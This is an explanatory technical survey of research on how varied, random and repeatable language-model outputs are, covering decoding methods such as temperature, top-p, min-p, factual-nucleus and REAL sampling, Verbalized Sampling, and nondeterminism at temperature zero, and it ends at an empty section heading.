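*NoveltyBench* has 1,100 prompts that should produce varied answers, such as requests for a riddle or the best car to buy. Zhang, Diddee and colleagues sampled ten answers to each prompt from each of 20 models at T = 1. The table shows some of the results.

| Model | Different answers out of ten | Utility (maximum 10) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 1.76 | 2.36 |
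| Gemini 2.0 Pro | 2.25 | 2.64 |
| GPT-4o | 2.88 | 3.27 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 3.03 | 3.77 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 5.66 | 4.63 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 3.20 | 3.39 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 6.74 | 2.81 |

The utility score gives each new answer a quality rating from 1 to 10 and each repeated answer zero. Later answers count for less, on the assumption that a user has an 80% chance of asking for another answer each time. Llama 3.2 1B gave the most varied answers, but its low utility suggests many of them were poor. Gemma 2 2B had the highest utility of all 20 models. Smaller models tended to be more varied than larger ones from the same family.

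Eight of the researchers also answered 100 of the prompts themselves. When asked for the best car to get in 2023, they named eight different cars, while five answers from GPT-4o all recommended the Toyota RAV4 Hybrid. The eight people worked or studied at the same institution, so a broader group would probably have given more varied answers.

Greedy decoding (T = 0) would give the same answer every time, so moving to T = 1 adds fewer than two new answers in ten responses for the Claude, Gemini and GPT models in the table. *NoveltyBench* doesn't show how many more a temperature of 1.2 or 1.5 would add.

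Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, ran a larger test using embeddings. They took 100 open-ended requests from real chatbot conversations and collected 50 answers to each one from each of more than 70 models, 25 of which they report in detail. With T = 1.0 and top-p at 0.9, the average similarity between a model's answers to one request exceeded 0.8 in 79% of cases. These settings are less random than pure sampling, although they describe them as maximally aggressive.

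The paper also tested a temperature of 2.0 with min-p at 0.1. Similarity still exceeded 0.8 in 61.2% of cases. The text describes this as the share of individual answer pairs, but the chart shows averages for each request. If the chart is right, the new settings made a modest difference.

Different models also gave similar answers, with the average similarity between two models ranging from 0.71 to 0.82. When asked for a motto for a social media page about success and wealth, two of Alibaba's Qwen models produced the same one, "Empower Your Journey: Unlock Success, Build Wealth, Transform Yourself." Switching between chatbots may therefore add less variety than a user would expect.

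### Is 0.8 a high similarity?

Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) argue in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* that these numbers exaggerate the problem. Jiang and colleagues had compared their results with pairs of answers to unrelated prompts, which have a similarity of only 0.1 to 0.2. Schaeffer and colleagues instead used pairs of the original answers that gave different ideas in response to the same prompt. The median similarity of these pairs was 0.70 to 0.72, and 20–32% exceeded 0.8. The pairs in the original study exceeded 0.8 two to three times as often, so some repetition of ideas remains after this correction.

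Schaeffer and colleagues also examined the best-known example from *Artificial Hivemind*, in which 25 models wrote metaphors about time. *Artificial Hivemind* had described two main clusters of answers, one about a river and one about a weaver. They used a language model to label 2,150 of the original study's answers from 43 models, and found a river in 90.2% and weaving in only 3.3%. A river appeared in 80.5% of 750 answers from 15 newer models.

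Even with this correction, the models still seem to show little variety. Among newer answers that offered a single metaphor, the effective number of ideas was 1.86. This measure is the exponential of the entropy of the ideas' shares, so three equally common ideas would give exactly 3. Time was also one of the least varied of the twelve topics Schaeffer and colleagues tested.

Neither paper compares the models with people. "Time is a river" is an ancient metaphor, and a group of people might use it often too. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect human answers online but suspected that language models had written most of them. The small human comparison in *NoveltyBench* is therefore useful evidence that models are less varied than people, at least on its prompts.

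### Choosing at random on request

A request for a random number is easier to judge than a request for a story because the correct distribution is known. In *The Illusion of Stochasticity in LLMs*, Gu, De and colleagues (2026) asked models to pick a digit from 0 to 9 with equal probability, a number between 0 and 1, or a number from a bell curve. They repeated each request in 1,024 separate sessions. Models from Google's Gemini family and the open-weight Qwen3 family failed every test, and larger models did not solve the problem.

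Gu and colleagues then varied Qwen3's decoding settings one at a time, trying temperatures from 0 to 2, top-p from 0.1 to 1, and top-k from 10 to no limit. None produced the requested distribution. The best result for the bell curve came at a temperature of 1.8, and a correct sampler would do that badly only about 7 times in 100 million. Temperatures from 2.5 to 10 also failed, and the models often stopped putting their answers in the required format.

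The first token's probabilities help explain this. When Qwen3-8B had to answer without reasoning first, it gave one digit a probability of 66% and another 31%, while several had less than 0.01%. By the odds formula, the temperature would have to be above 12 for the top digit to be only twice as likely as one of those. The pretrained version gave every digit between 5% and 14%, which is further evidence that post-training narrows the distribution.

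A model that reasons before answering may also pick a number while writing its intermediate steps. A higher temperature can change those steps without making the final choices equally likely.

These failures can have practical consequences. In one test, a model had to choose one of four servers to inspect, each with equal probability, so that an attacker could not predict its choice. Gemini 3.1 Pro chose one of the same two servers in more than 99% of sessions. An attacker who learned this pattern could succeed 99.9% of the time, compared with 75% if the choice were random.

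The models did much better when the prompt supplied the randomness. Qwen3 models with at least 4 billion parameters could turn a random number between 0 and 1 into an evenly distributed digit. Gemini 2.5 Pro also chose digits roughly evenly when shown all its previous choices, although it tended to avoid repeating recent ones.

### Asking for several answers at once

A model can also avoid repeating its earlier answers in creative tasks if they are in its context. In *NoveltyBench*, three leading models were about as varied as the human writers when they were told to give a different answer each time and their previous answers stayed in the conversation. Rephrasing the prompt or asking for unique answers helped only slightly.

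In Verbalized Sampling, a method from Zhang, Yu and colleagues, the model is prompted for several answers in one reply, such as five, with a probability for each. The prompt can also request answers with probabilities below a threshold such as 0.10, which pushes the model towards less typical ones. The software then shows the whole set or picks one answer at random, either with equal chances or weighted by the stated probabilities. The method needs no access to the model's logits or decoding settings.

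They argue that post-training makes a model give the most typical response to any prompt. If the prompt asks for one joke, that response is a very common joke. If it asks for a set of jokes with probabilities, the most typical response is a varied set that resembles the range of jokes in the pretraining data.

In creative writing, the method produced 1.6 to 2.1 times the embedding-based diversity of separate requests for one answer each. The table also shows a simpler alternative, which is to ask for a list without probabilities.

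| Test | One answer at a time | Plain list | List with probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poems: variety rated by people (1–4) | 1.90 | 2.07 | 2.39 |
| Stories: variety rated by people (1–4) | 2.74 | 2.76 | 3.06 |
| Jokes: variety rated by people (1–4) | 1.83 | 2.93 | 3.01 |
| Questions with many answers: share of valid answers found | 10% | 64% | 67% |
| Same questions: share of answers that were correct | 100% | 96% | 96% |
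| Questions with one answer: accuracy | 31.0% | 31.3% | 32.9% |

Including probabilities seems to matter for poems and stories, but a list without them gets most of the benefit for jokes and for questions such as "Name a US state". Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *No Single Best Model for Diversity*, also found that asking models to list as many valid answers as possible at once gave more varied sets than asking for one or two at a time.

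Verbalized Sampling's effect on quality varied by model. With the basic version, an AI judge's average score for GPT-4.1's poems fell from 68.6 to 63.7, while Claude 3.7 Sonnet's rose from 60.6 to 69.7. A version that spread the request over several turns gave GPT-4.1 a score of 69.6, slightly above its original 68.6.

Zhang, Yu and colleagues also varied the temperature of GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash from 0.4 to 1.4. At these temperatures, Verbalized Sampling balanced variety and quality better than either alternative, and changing the temperature as well improved the balance further. Temperature can therefore help with variety, but the prompt made the larger difference.

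The method can also make conversations more varied. In one experiment, models played potential donors talking to a charity fundraiser, and the software picked one of several candidate replies at each turn. The average diversity of replies within a conversation rose from 0.58 to 0.66, compared with 0.72 in the original human conversations. The amounts the models agreed to donate also came closer to those of real people. A chatbot using this method would be slower and more expensive because it would have to write several replies for each one it showed.

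### Variety without much randomness

Raising the temperature to 1 makes the content of leading chatbots' replies only slightly more varied, though the supposed tradeoff between reliability and variety depends on such an effect. Accuracy also hardly changed in the earlier experiments with short factual answers. Both results probably occur because post-training narrows the range of likely outputs, so a random draw is less likely to pick either a false date or a fresh metaphor.

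More variety can still bring more errors, even though the tradeoff is weak for temperature. In the questions with many valid answers, asking for a list produced more than six times as many of them, but about 4% of the answers were wrong, compared with almost none before the prompt changed. A model asked for a US state is unlikely to be wrong if it names only California and Texas, but it may run out of correct answers if it has to keep finding new ones.

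For questions with one right answer, the accuracy figures count only the answer the model gave the highest probability, or the first answer in a plain list. If the five candidates all differ, at most one can be correct, so a chatbot that picked among them at random would be wrong more often than these figures suggest. Verbalized Sampling preserves accuracy on such questions only if the software shows the top answer, and the user then sees none of the added variety.

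## Can a decoding method keep variety without adding errors?

Some decoding methods make fewer errors than top-p sampling at the same level of variety, but the clearest evidence comes from models without post-training. On post-trained models, the reported gains are smaller, depend on tuning, or have little to do with variety.

Any method can reduce errors by reducing randomness, as greedy decoding does. A new method therefore has to make fewer errors than ordinary settings that give the same variety. Suppose greedy decoding gives replies that are accurate 90% of the time and score 30 on average for lively wording, while top-p gives replies that are accurate 80% of the time and score 40. Tossing a coin for each prompt to choose between the two settings would average 85% accuracy and a score of 35, so a new method with those results would be no improvement.

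Comparisons can also mislead if researchers try more settings of one method than of the other. Suppose two methods both have a true accuracy of 70% at every setting, and chance shifts each measured score by about one percentage point. A researcher who tests one setting of the first method and takes the best of ten settings of the second will, on average, report about 70% for the first and 71.5% for the second.

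### Less randomness later in the sentence

Lee and colleagues, who compared greedy decoding with top-p on FactualityPrompts, suspected that randomness does more harm late in a sentence than early. Almost any grammatical opening can lead to a true sentence, but few continuations of "Samuel Witwer's father is" are true. Their method, factual-nucleus sampling, lowers the top-p threshold as the sentence goes on. For the t-th token of a sentence, the threshold is

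p_t = max(ω, p × λ^(t−1))

where p is the starting value, λ is the rate of decay and ω is a floor. After each full stop, the threshold returns to p.

With p = 0.9, λ = 0.9 and ω = 0.3, the first four thresholds are 0.90, 0.81, 0.73 and 0.66. The threshold falls to 0.35 at the tenth token and reaches the floor of 0.3 at the twelfth. Suppose the breakfast probabilities (0.665 for toast, 0.245 for eggs and 0.090 for soup) applied at every position in a sentence. At the first three positions, the program would keep toast and eggs. From the fourth position on, toast alone would reach the threshold, so the program would always pick it. With a floor of 0.7, the program could still pick eggs at any position.

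The table shows results for a model with 1.3 billion parameters on true prompts. The diversity score is based on how many different four-word sequences appear in ten continuations of the same prompt.

| Method | Entity errors | Diversity | Repetitive text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 39.9% | 0.05 | 33.1% |
| Top-p (0.9) | 52.4% | 0.88 | 0.2% |
| Decay only | 41.1% | 0.43 | 30.7% |
| Decay and reset | 41.5% | 0.52 | 10.3% |
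| Full method, ω = 0.3 | 42.1% | 0.55 | 7.1% |
| Full method, ω = 0.7 | 46.2% | 0.78 | 1.2% |

With a floor of 0.7, the method removed half of the errors that top-p had added to greedy decoding, and kept almost 90% of top-p's diversity. By the same measure, a sample of Wikipedia articles scored 0.77. The lower floor removed over four fifths of the added errors but reduced diversity much more.

Lee and colleagues also tested top-p at six thresholds from 0.3 to 0.9, and factual-nucleus sampling still produced fewer entity errors at the same level of diversity. They did not make the same comparison with lower temperatures.

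Further training helped more than the decoding method did. Lee and colleagues trained their largest model on Wikipedia sentences, put the article's title before each sentence, and made the model learn only from the second half of the sentence. Entity errors under top-p fell from 33.3% to 18.3%. Factual-nucleus sampling then reduced them to 14.5%, but it also cut the diversity score from 0.68 to 0.33.

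The method looks weaker on a post-trained model. Yang and colleagues tested it, with a floor of 0.7, on Llama 2 7B in conversations based on a passage of background knowledge.

| Method | Judged faithful | Creative use |
|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 86.9% | 30.0 |
| Factual-nucleus | 82.0% | 32.9 |
| Top-p (0.9) | 79.7% | 34.3 |

Using greedy decoding for a random third of the prompts and top-p for the rest would score about 82.1% and 32.9, so the method did no better on these two measures than this random mix of two standard settings.

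Factual-nucleus sampling did worse on short answers. On Natural Questions, a test of factual question answering, Llama 2 7B got 24.4% right with it and 32.5% with greedy decoding. The formula may explain this, because it sets the threshold highest at the start of a sentence, which is where the fact comes if the answer is simply "Canberra". A full stop in an abbreviation could also reset the threshold in the middle of a sentence.

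### Predicting where randomness does harm

A token's position is only a rough guide to whether randomness will cause an error. A model may spread probability across many tokens because it doesn't know who wrote a film, or because the next sentence could begin in many ways. A random choice is risky in the first case and harmless in the second, but the probabilities can look much the same.

*REAL Sampling* (Chang, Peng and colleagues, 2024) tells these cases apart by comparing models of different sizes. Larger models tend to be more certain who wrote the film, but even a perfect model couldn't be certain how the next sentence will begin. For each position in a text, the method estimates how the entropy of the next-token probabilities falls as models grow, and extends that curve to an infinitely large model. The entropy at that point estimates how open the choice is. The actual model's entropy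 minus this estimate, called the residual entropy, indicates how much of the uncertainty comes from gaps in what the model has learned.

The method then sets the top-p threshold to

p = exp(−d/T)

where d is the residual entropy. T is a setting that controls the overall amount of randomness, separate from the sampling temperature. With T = 2, a residual entropy of 0.1 gives a threshold of 0.95, while a residual entropy of 2 gives 0.37.

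Running several models for every token would be slow, so a small model with 70 million parameters predicts the curve from the text so far. Chang and colleagues trained it without human labels to match the entropies of Pythia, a family of open-weight models in several sizes. The small model is too small to store details such as how many screenwriters a film had, but it can learn that the text usually allows few choices for a name and more for the start of a clause.

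Chang and colleagues also proved an upper limit on the method's threshold, assuming that the estimate of residual entropy is exact and that the model's top tokens are all true and in the right proportions. The threshold is then at most g^(1/T), where g is the ideal threshold, which separates these true tokens from the false ones. At T = 1, the method's threshold never exceeds the ideal. At T = 2, however, the limit is 0.60 when the ideal threshold is 0.36. The guarantee doesn't cover a model that ranks a false token first, and lowering the top-p threshold can't correct that error, because top-p always keeps the top token.

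With a 6.9-billion-parameter Pythia model, REAL sampling gave more factual text than top-p on FactualityPrompts at every level of diversity tested. A simpler version, which lowered the threshold whenever the predicted entropy was high, did worse. This suggests that separating ignorance from open choices helps. The predictor also improved text from OPT, a family of models it had not been trained on.

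Human ratings gave weaker support. Two workers judged each of 100 pairs of continuations comparing REAL sampling with top-p, at settings that gave the two methods similar diversity. Workers rated REAL sampling better overall in 29.5% of judgments and worse in 17%. They rated it more factual in 26% and less factual in 20.5%, a difference that chance could explain.

Chang and colleagues also combined the method with contrastive decoding, which favours tokens that a large model rates more highly than a small one does. The combination beat top-p on factuality by 35.5% to 21.5%, but contrastive decoding alone also beat top-p, by 31% to 19.5%. When raters compared the combination with contrastive decoding, the two were almost even on factuality, at 23.5% to 23%.

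These experiments used models without post-training. Post-training makes models assign high probability to many wrong answers, so a method that relies on signs of uncertainty may miss more errors in a current chatbot. Chang and colleagues also say that the method needs at least three models of different sizes trained on the same data, which many deployers would not have.

### The dispute over min-p

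Min-p, which keeps fewer tokens when the model is confident, needs no extra model. Nguyen and colleagues reported that it improved quality and diversity on tests of science, mathematics and creative writing. If so, developers could raise the temperature for variety and rely on min-p to prevent nonsense. The paper was among the highest-scoring submissions to ICLR 2025, a leading machine learning conference.

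In *Min-p, Max Exaggeration*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and Denisov-Blanch (2025) re-examined the evidence and concluded that it did not support these claims. In a blog post of the same title, Schaeffer (2025) says the critique began with a doctoral student who spent three months trying to improve on min-p. The student came to feel that all sampling methods were roughly equal and that selective reporting could make any of them look best.

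Part of the dispute concerns a study in which people rated the quality and diversity of text generated with min-p, top-p and plain sampling (no truncation) at temperatures of 1, 2 and 3. The original paper left out the scores for plain sampling, a third of the data. It stated that min-p "consistently" scored higher than top-p, but based this on a single test that pooled all the settings. Half of the settings used top-p at 0.1, which is close to greedy decoding and leaves little room for varied text.

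Schaeffer and colleagues analysed the other half, comparing min-p with two alternatives on two ratings at three temperatures, which made twelve comparisons. Min-p was significantly better in five of them at the 5% level. After a correction for multiple comparisons, only its advantage in quality over plain sampling at T = 3 remained significant. Min-p had the higher average in all twelve, which is some evidence in its favour, but much weaker evidence than twelve separate studies would provide, because the same 53 people gave all the ratings.

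This study could barely test min-p's main supposed advantage at high temperatures, because the program truncated the set of candidate tokens before applying the temperature. In that order, top-p also excludes unlikely tokens.

According to Schaeffer and colleagues, the min-p researchers replied that the settings with top-p at 0.1 were "quite experimental". They added the missing scores to their paper and ran a new study, which applied temperature first and used top-p at 0.9 and 0.95. Its participants read one complete story instead of three short paragraphs.

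In the new study, min-p beat the alternatives in some conditions at temperatures of 2 and 3. But in those conditions it scored lower on both quality and diversity than it did at less extreme temperatures. Min-p can therefore limit the damage from a very high temperature, but the study gives users little reason to choose one.

The other main disagreement is about tuning. Schaeffer and colleagues tested nine open-weight models, in versions with and without post-training, on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. They used 31 temperatures from 0 to 3, and six values each for top-k, top-p and min-p. To give the methods equal chances, they drew the same number of settings at random for each, took each method's best score, and repeated this 150 times. Min-p generally did no better than the other methods.

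The min-p researchers objected that the prompts used a format intended only for Llama models. Schaeffer and colleagues repeated the experiment with the standard format, and min-p came out ahead for 2 of 12 models.

This is good evidence that min-p doesn't raise the best accuracy a model can reach. It is weaker evidence about variety, because the best settings for mathematics are probably at low temperatures, where all the methods behave similarly. A better test would compare the methods' accuracy at equal levels of diversity.

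Unequal tuning may also have affected the creative writing results. In that test, an AI judge compared each method's text with text from plain sampling at T = 1. Schaeffer and colleagues found that min-p was tried with about twice as many settings as top-p and ten times as many as plain sampling. The min-p paper reported a win rate of 52.0% for min-p and 50.1% for top-p. Another min-p setting won only 50.1% of the time, and another top-p setting won 50.4%.

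Another method that adapts to the model's confidence also made little difference. Ravfogel and colleagues had found that top-p sets contain the actual next word less often than p implies, so they adjusted the threshold at each level of entropy to correct this. On a small OPT model, one automatic measure of text quality rose from 0.920 to 0.933, and another fell from 0.843 to 0.840. They did not test factual accuracy.

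### Matching the temperature to the conversation

A chatbot may have to answer a question about engineering and then chat about cats. *Dynamic Stochastic Decoding Strategy for Open-Domain Dialogue Generation* (Li, Mi and colleagues, 2024) proposes choosing a separate temperature for each. A small network attached to the chatbot uses the conversation to predict how similar several replies would be. It lowers the temperature if it predicts very similar replies and raises it if it predicts varied ones.

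To train the network, Li and colleagues had the chatbot write several replies to each prompt and used another model to measure how similar the replies were. The simplest version lowers the temperature linearly as the predicted similarity rises. With a slope of 5, a prompt with a predicted similarity 0.1 above average gets a temperature of 0.5, and one 0.1 below average gets 1.5.

A chatbot's answers to a question can also vary because it hasn't learned the right one, and the method would then raise the temperature for that question. Li and colleagues reduced this problem by removing factual questions with very varied replies from the training data, along with small talk that had very similar replies. The network therefore learned partly from their judgment about which kinds of prompts should have varied answers.

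The main tests of the method used two Chinese chatbots with 300 and 350 million parameters. For one of them, using top-p, overlap with the correct answers to questions about people rose from 0.40 to 0.45 on a scale from 0 to 1. In small talk, the share of distinct two-word sequences rose from 0.46 to 0.54, and human judges found the small talk about as fluent and relevant as before. In a smaller test on GPT-3.5, a post-trained model, wording became much more varied, but overlap with the correct answers rose only from 0.111 to 0.115.

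All of these comparisons were with a fixed temperature of 1. A lower fixed temperature might have matched the method on the factual questions, and a higher one might have produced equally varied small talk. The method's advantage would be handling both with one system, but a simple program that recognised questions and switched between two temperatures might do that too.

In *Read the Room Before Your Model Generates*, Kong and Lin (2026) used a small network to place a conversation on five scales, such as rigorous to brainstorming and formal to playful. The network's input is the internal activity of the post-trained version of Llama 3.1 8B as it processes the prompt. They trained the network on about 34,000 prompts that GPT-4o had sorted into nine types. Their comparison included several fixed temperatures.

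Kong and Lin chose a temperature by hand for each type, from 0.30 for rigorous to 1.50 for playful. The program combines them as

T = Σ |ρ_i| × [(1 + ρ_i)/2 × τ_i⁺ + (1 − ρ_i)/2 × τ_i⁻] / Σ |ρ_i|

where τ_i⁺ and τ_i⁻ are the temperatures at the two ends of scale i. The position ρ_i runs from −1 to 1, and scales on which the conversation is near the middle count for less.

Suppose a prompt scores 0.6 towards rigorous (temperature 0.30) rather than brainstorming (1.40), and 0.2 towards formal (0.55) rather than playful (1.50). The first scale gives a temperature of 0.52 and the second gives 0.93. If these were the only two scales, the average weighted by score would be 0.62.

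The table compares this method with fixed settings. The first column is the share of goals the model achieved in role-played social scenes. The second is how often, after adjusting for length, an AI judge preferred its replies to a reference model's. The third is an AI judge's score out of 10 for conversations. The last is accuracy on GSM8K.

| Setting | Social goals | Preferred replies | Conversation | Mathematics |
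|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kong and Lin's method | 80.2% | 30.0% | 7.91 | 65.3% |
| Greedy | 75.8% | 22.9% | 7.79 | 77.2% |
| T = 0.5 | 75.4% | 23.6% | 7.79 | 69.5% |
| T = 0.7 | 78.0% | 25.7% | 7.83 | 69.1% |
| T = 1.0 | 76.9% | 23.4% | 7.61 | 62.4% |
| T = 1.5 | 69.9% | 8.6% | 6.76 | 45.2% |

The best fixed temperature for the first three tests was 0.7. The method's lead over that setting was statistically significant only for preferred replies, where the gain was 4.4 percentage points with a margin of error of 3.9.

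Even this gain depended on a training setting that controls how far apart the network pushes different types of conversation. When Kong and Lin raised it from 0.3 to 1.0, the share of preferred replies fell to 25.5%, about the same as with a fixed temperature of 0.7. On this test, the method chose temperatures between 0.77 and 1.01, but the fixed settings did not include 0.8 or 0.9, so one of those may do better than any fixed temperature in the table.

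The method did badly on mathematics because it classed only 5% of the problems as rigorous and 25% as brainstorming, and chose temperatures of about 0.8 to 0.9. The fixed settings in the same column show that temperature can greatly affect a post-trained model's accuracy when an answer takes many steps. Accuracy was 15 points lower at T = 1 than under greedy decoding, a much larger loss than in the experiments with short factual answers.

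*Adaptive Decoding via Latent Preference Optimization* (Dhuliawala and colleagues, 2024) proposes a third approach. As Kong and Lin describe it, an added module, trained on preferences between sampled replies, predicts a temperature for each prompt or each token. This avoids setting temperatures by hand, but the module can learn to avoid factual errors only if the preferences penalise them. Kong and Lin did not test this method or the one from Li and colleagues, because reproducing either would have required many design choices of their own. Their results therefore don't show which of the three works best.

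Kong and Lin's tests also didn't measure variety or count false statements. A higher rate of preferred replies is useful to a developer, but it could come from better tone or clearer sentences, without any change in variety or factual accuracy.

### Combining two sets of probabilities

Yang and colleagues took another approach with CoDe (Collaborative Decoding), which seeks livelier wording without any random draws. It is for chatbots that answer from a document. At each step, the model calculates one set of logits with the document in its prompt and another without it. The first set favours faithful replies, and the second favours the model's natural way of talking. CoDe combines them as

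combined logit = α × (logit with document) + (1 − α) × (logit without document)

The weight α is higher when the model is more confident with the document than without it, and when the two sets of probabilities disagree. Confidence here is the square root of the top token's probability divided by the entropy.

Suppose the document gives a basketball player's career length as 15 seasons, but the model learned 14 in training. With the document, the logits are 2 for "15" and 1 for "14". Without it, they are 0 and 2. At the settings Yang and colleagues used, α is about 0.75, so the combined logits are about 1.5 for "15" and 1.25 for "14", which favors the correct answer. With equal weights, the logits would be 1 and 1.5, which would favor "14".

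A second step takes the four most likely tokens and raises the scores of those most closely connected to the document. The program then picks the token with the highest score.

Sampling made six post-trained models less faithful in these tests, as described earlier. The next table adds the results for CoDe. The score for varied wording is based on the share of distinct words and phrases.

| Model | Judged faithful, greedy | Judged faithful, CoDe | Varied wording, greedy | Varied wording, top-k | Varied wording, CoDe |
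|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 86.9% | 90.8% | 31.4 | 36.2 | 35.6 |
| Mistral 7B | 89.8% | 91.3% | 34.2 | 35.2 | 35.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 92.2% | 94.0% | 34.4 | 36.0 | 35.7 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 90.5% | 92.9% | 37.7 | 40.0 | 39.4 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 91.2% | 92.8% | 36.8 | 37.3 | 37.7 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 91.9% | 92.6% | 37.8 | 38.5 | 38.6 |

CoDe was more faithful than greedy decoding in every model, and its wording was about as varied as that of top-k sampling. It was also more faithful than top-k sampling, so it can't be just a compromise between the two methods. The gains were small in the largest model, where sampling had reduced faithfulness only slightly.

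CoDe did not match sampling on every measure. Top-k sampling scored higher than both CoDe and greedy decoding for creative use of the document in all six models. CoDe's scores were close to those of greedy decoding in five models and lower in Mistral 7B. But human raters, who saw only replies from Llama 2 7B, found CoDe more creative than greedy decoding, by 1.25 to 1.

Yang and colleagues also tuned the methods unevenly. They tested a range of values for CoDe's settings on one of the comparison datasets, but used only one setting each for top-p and top-k. Less random settings for those two methods might have narrowed the gap in faithfulness. They also supplied documents that people had already picked out as relevant, whereas a deployed chatbot would sometimes retrieve the wrong one.

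Because CoDe makes no random choices, it always gives the same reply to the same conversation and document. It can make a single reply less stilted, but a user who starts again with the same question won't get a different idea.

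## Are repeated answers consistent, and are consistent answers correct?

A language model's repeated answers often differ in wording even at temperature zero, and answers that agree in meaning are often wrong. On a set of hard science questions, nearly half of the answers GPT-4.1 gave most consistently were false. Randomness can still help accuracy, because a program can draw several answers and take the most common one, or treat disagreement as a warning. Neither method catches an error the model makes every time.

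### Why temperature zero doesn't guarantee identical text

Greedy decoding often produces different text from the same prompt, even though it makes no random draws. This happens because computers round numbers, which makes a sum depend on the order of the additions. Suppose a computer keeps only three significant digits. If it adds 4 to 1,000, it rounds 1,004 to 1,000, and adding another 4 gives 1,000 again. If it adds the two 4s first, it gets 8, and then rounds 1,008 to 1,010. Real chips keep more digits, but a large model performs billions of additions for each token, and small differences reach the logits.

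Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) shows that the main cause of these differences is the number of requests the server is handling, which changes the order of additions. Servers process requests from different customers in batches, and the software splits up the sums differently for small and large batches. Customers can't see how busy the server is, so the changes look random to them. A common explanation is that graphics chips run many calculations at once and add up the results in whatever order they finish, but when the same chip multiplied the same two large matrices 1,000 times, the results were identical.

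Most of these differences have no effect on the text, but they can change it when the top two tokens are almost tied. If the logits are 12.001 and 12.000, a shift of 0.002 can reverse their order, and greedy decoding then picks the other token. Every later token depends on that choice, so the two replies may soon have little in common.

Thinking Machines Lab gave the open-weight model Qwen3-235B the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature 0. The model wrote 80 different replies, and the most common one appeared only 78 times. All the replies were identical for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 of them gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 gave it as "New York City". Both are true, so this first difference changed the wording without adding an error.

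The researchers then rewrote the software to add numbers in the same order regardless of batch size, and all 1,000 replies matched. The change slowed the server. In a test with a smaller model, 1,000 requests took 26 seconds with the standard software, 55 seconds with the first version of the fix and 42 seconds with an improved version.

The slowdown can be greater on a busy server. In one case, *LLM-42* (2026) measured a 56% drop in the speed of a whole batch because one request in it needed repeatable output. More recently, Xin, Feng and colleagues (2026) reduced the slowdown in *Detent* to between 4% and 17% more time per token than normal. Existing repeatable modes took 1.67 to 10.3 times as long as normal in the same tests.

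Fixing the batch problem may not make outputs repeatable, because servers also split long prompts into pieces and reuse earlier calculations. *Vosti* (Qin, Du and colleagues, 2026) tested the repeatable modes of the programs vLLM and SGLang. vLLM's mode produced identical logits in every comparison with Llama 3.1 8B, but with Gemma 3 4B both modes failed some comparisons of every kind, including those that changed only the batch. Many of these mismatches may be harmless, since a difference in logits changes greedy text only when the top tokens are nearly tied. Qin and colleagues also built their own program, which matched in all 5,488 comparisons.

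People who run open-weight models can choose such software, but customers of a hosted model generally depend on the provider. A provider can also replace the model behind an unchanged name, and no decoding setting prevents that. In *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, Ding (2026) analysed thousands of test runs by graduate students. The students had not recorded which dated version of each model they used, so Ding had to repeat part of the experiment with fixed versions to check that the pattern held. A provider may also accept a setting and then ignore it. *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (Althoubi, 2026) reports that one provider did this with an instruction to switch a model's reasoning on or off.

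### When the answer changes as well as the wording

Atil, Aykent and colleagues (2024), in *Non-Determinism of "Deterministic" LLM Settings*, measured how often these differences change the answer. They ran five models ten times each on eight sets of multiple-choice questions, at temperature 0 with a fixed seed. A model's accuracy on one set varied by up to 15 percentage points between runs. The table shows some results from tests whose prompts included a few solved examples.

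| Model and questions | Identical text in all ten runs | Same answer in all ten runs | Median accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, logical deduction | 36.8% | 99.6% | 100% |
| GPT-4o, European history | 9.1% | 81.2% | 81.5% |
| GPT-4o, college mathematics | 0% | 50.0% | 69.0% |
| Llama 3 70B, college mathematics | 0% | 25.0% | 54.5% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo, college mathematics | 76.0% | 89.0% | 38.0% |

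On logical deduction, GPT-4o usually varied its wording but almost never changed its answer. On college mathematics, it changed its answer to half of the questions at least once. Models that wrote longer replies tended to be less stable, probably because a longer reply has more points where two tokens are almost equally likely and the choice between them can change from run to run.

Atil and colleagues could only guess at the cause because they could not see inside the providers' servers. But when they ran Llama 3 8B on their own machines, without the usual methods for speeding up a server, it gave identical output. This fits the explanation Thinking Machines Lab later gave.

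GPT-3.5 Turbo was the most repeatable of the three models on college mathematics, but also the least accurate. It got 61 of the 100 questions wrong in every run, so making its output perfectly repeatable would not have corrected any of those answers.

### Agreement without truth

Repeating a question with some randomness is a harder test of consistency than greedy decoding, but models can still repeat false answers. *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* (2026) examined errors by a DeepSeek model and by Sonnet, one of Anthropic's models. The DeepSeek model repeated four of its nine errors in all three additional answers, and Sonnet repeated two of its eight. One of the repeated errors attributed something to the wrong boxer, and another gave the wrong origin for the ambulance. Three additional answers are still a weak test, because a model that gives a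 false answer 80% of the time will repeat it in all three about half the time.

*Confidently Wrong* (2026) tested models on questions about financial reports, sampling eight extra answers to each question at T = 0.7. Qwen3-8B was unanimous on 82% of the questions and unanimously wrong on 19%, so nearly a quarter of its unanimous answers were wrong. Llama 3.1 8B was unanimous on only 36% and unanimously wrong on 5%, so about one in seven of its unanimous answers was wrong. Qwen was more accurate overall (69.9%, compared with 60.1%), but its agreement was a worse guide to which answers to trust.

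Ding's data show the same problem in a larger model. The 53 students collected 265,000 answers from three sizes of GPT-4.1, sampling 50 answers per question at T = 1. Some questions came from GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions with four options each, and others from a mathematics competition. The full GPT-4.1 gave the same answer at least 80% of the time on 77% of the science questions, and 48% of those consistent answers were wrong. The smaller GPT-4.1 mini was less consistent but about as accurate.

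Higher agreement tended to go with higher accuracy in all of Ding's comparisons, with rank correlations between 0.20 and 0.59 (1 would be a perfect match). But part of the agreement on multiple-choice questions was about an option's position rather than its content. A model that favours the second option will look consistent only while the options stay in the same order. Althoubi reports that when Ding shuffled the options, the accuracy of the most common answer fell from 50% to 29%.

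### Taking a vote

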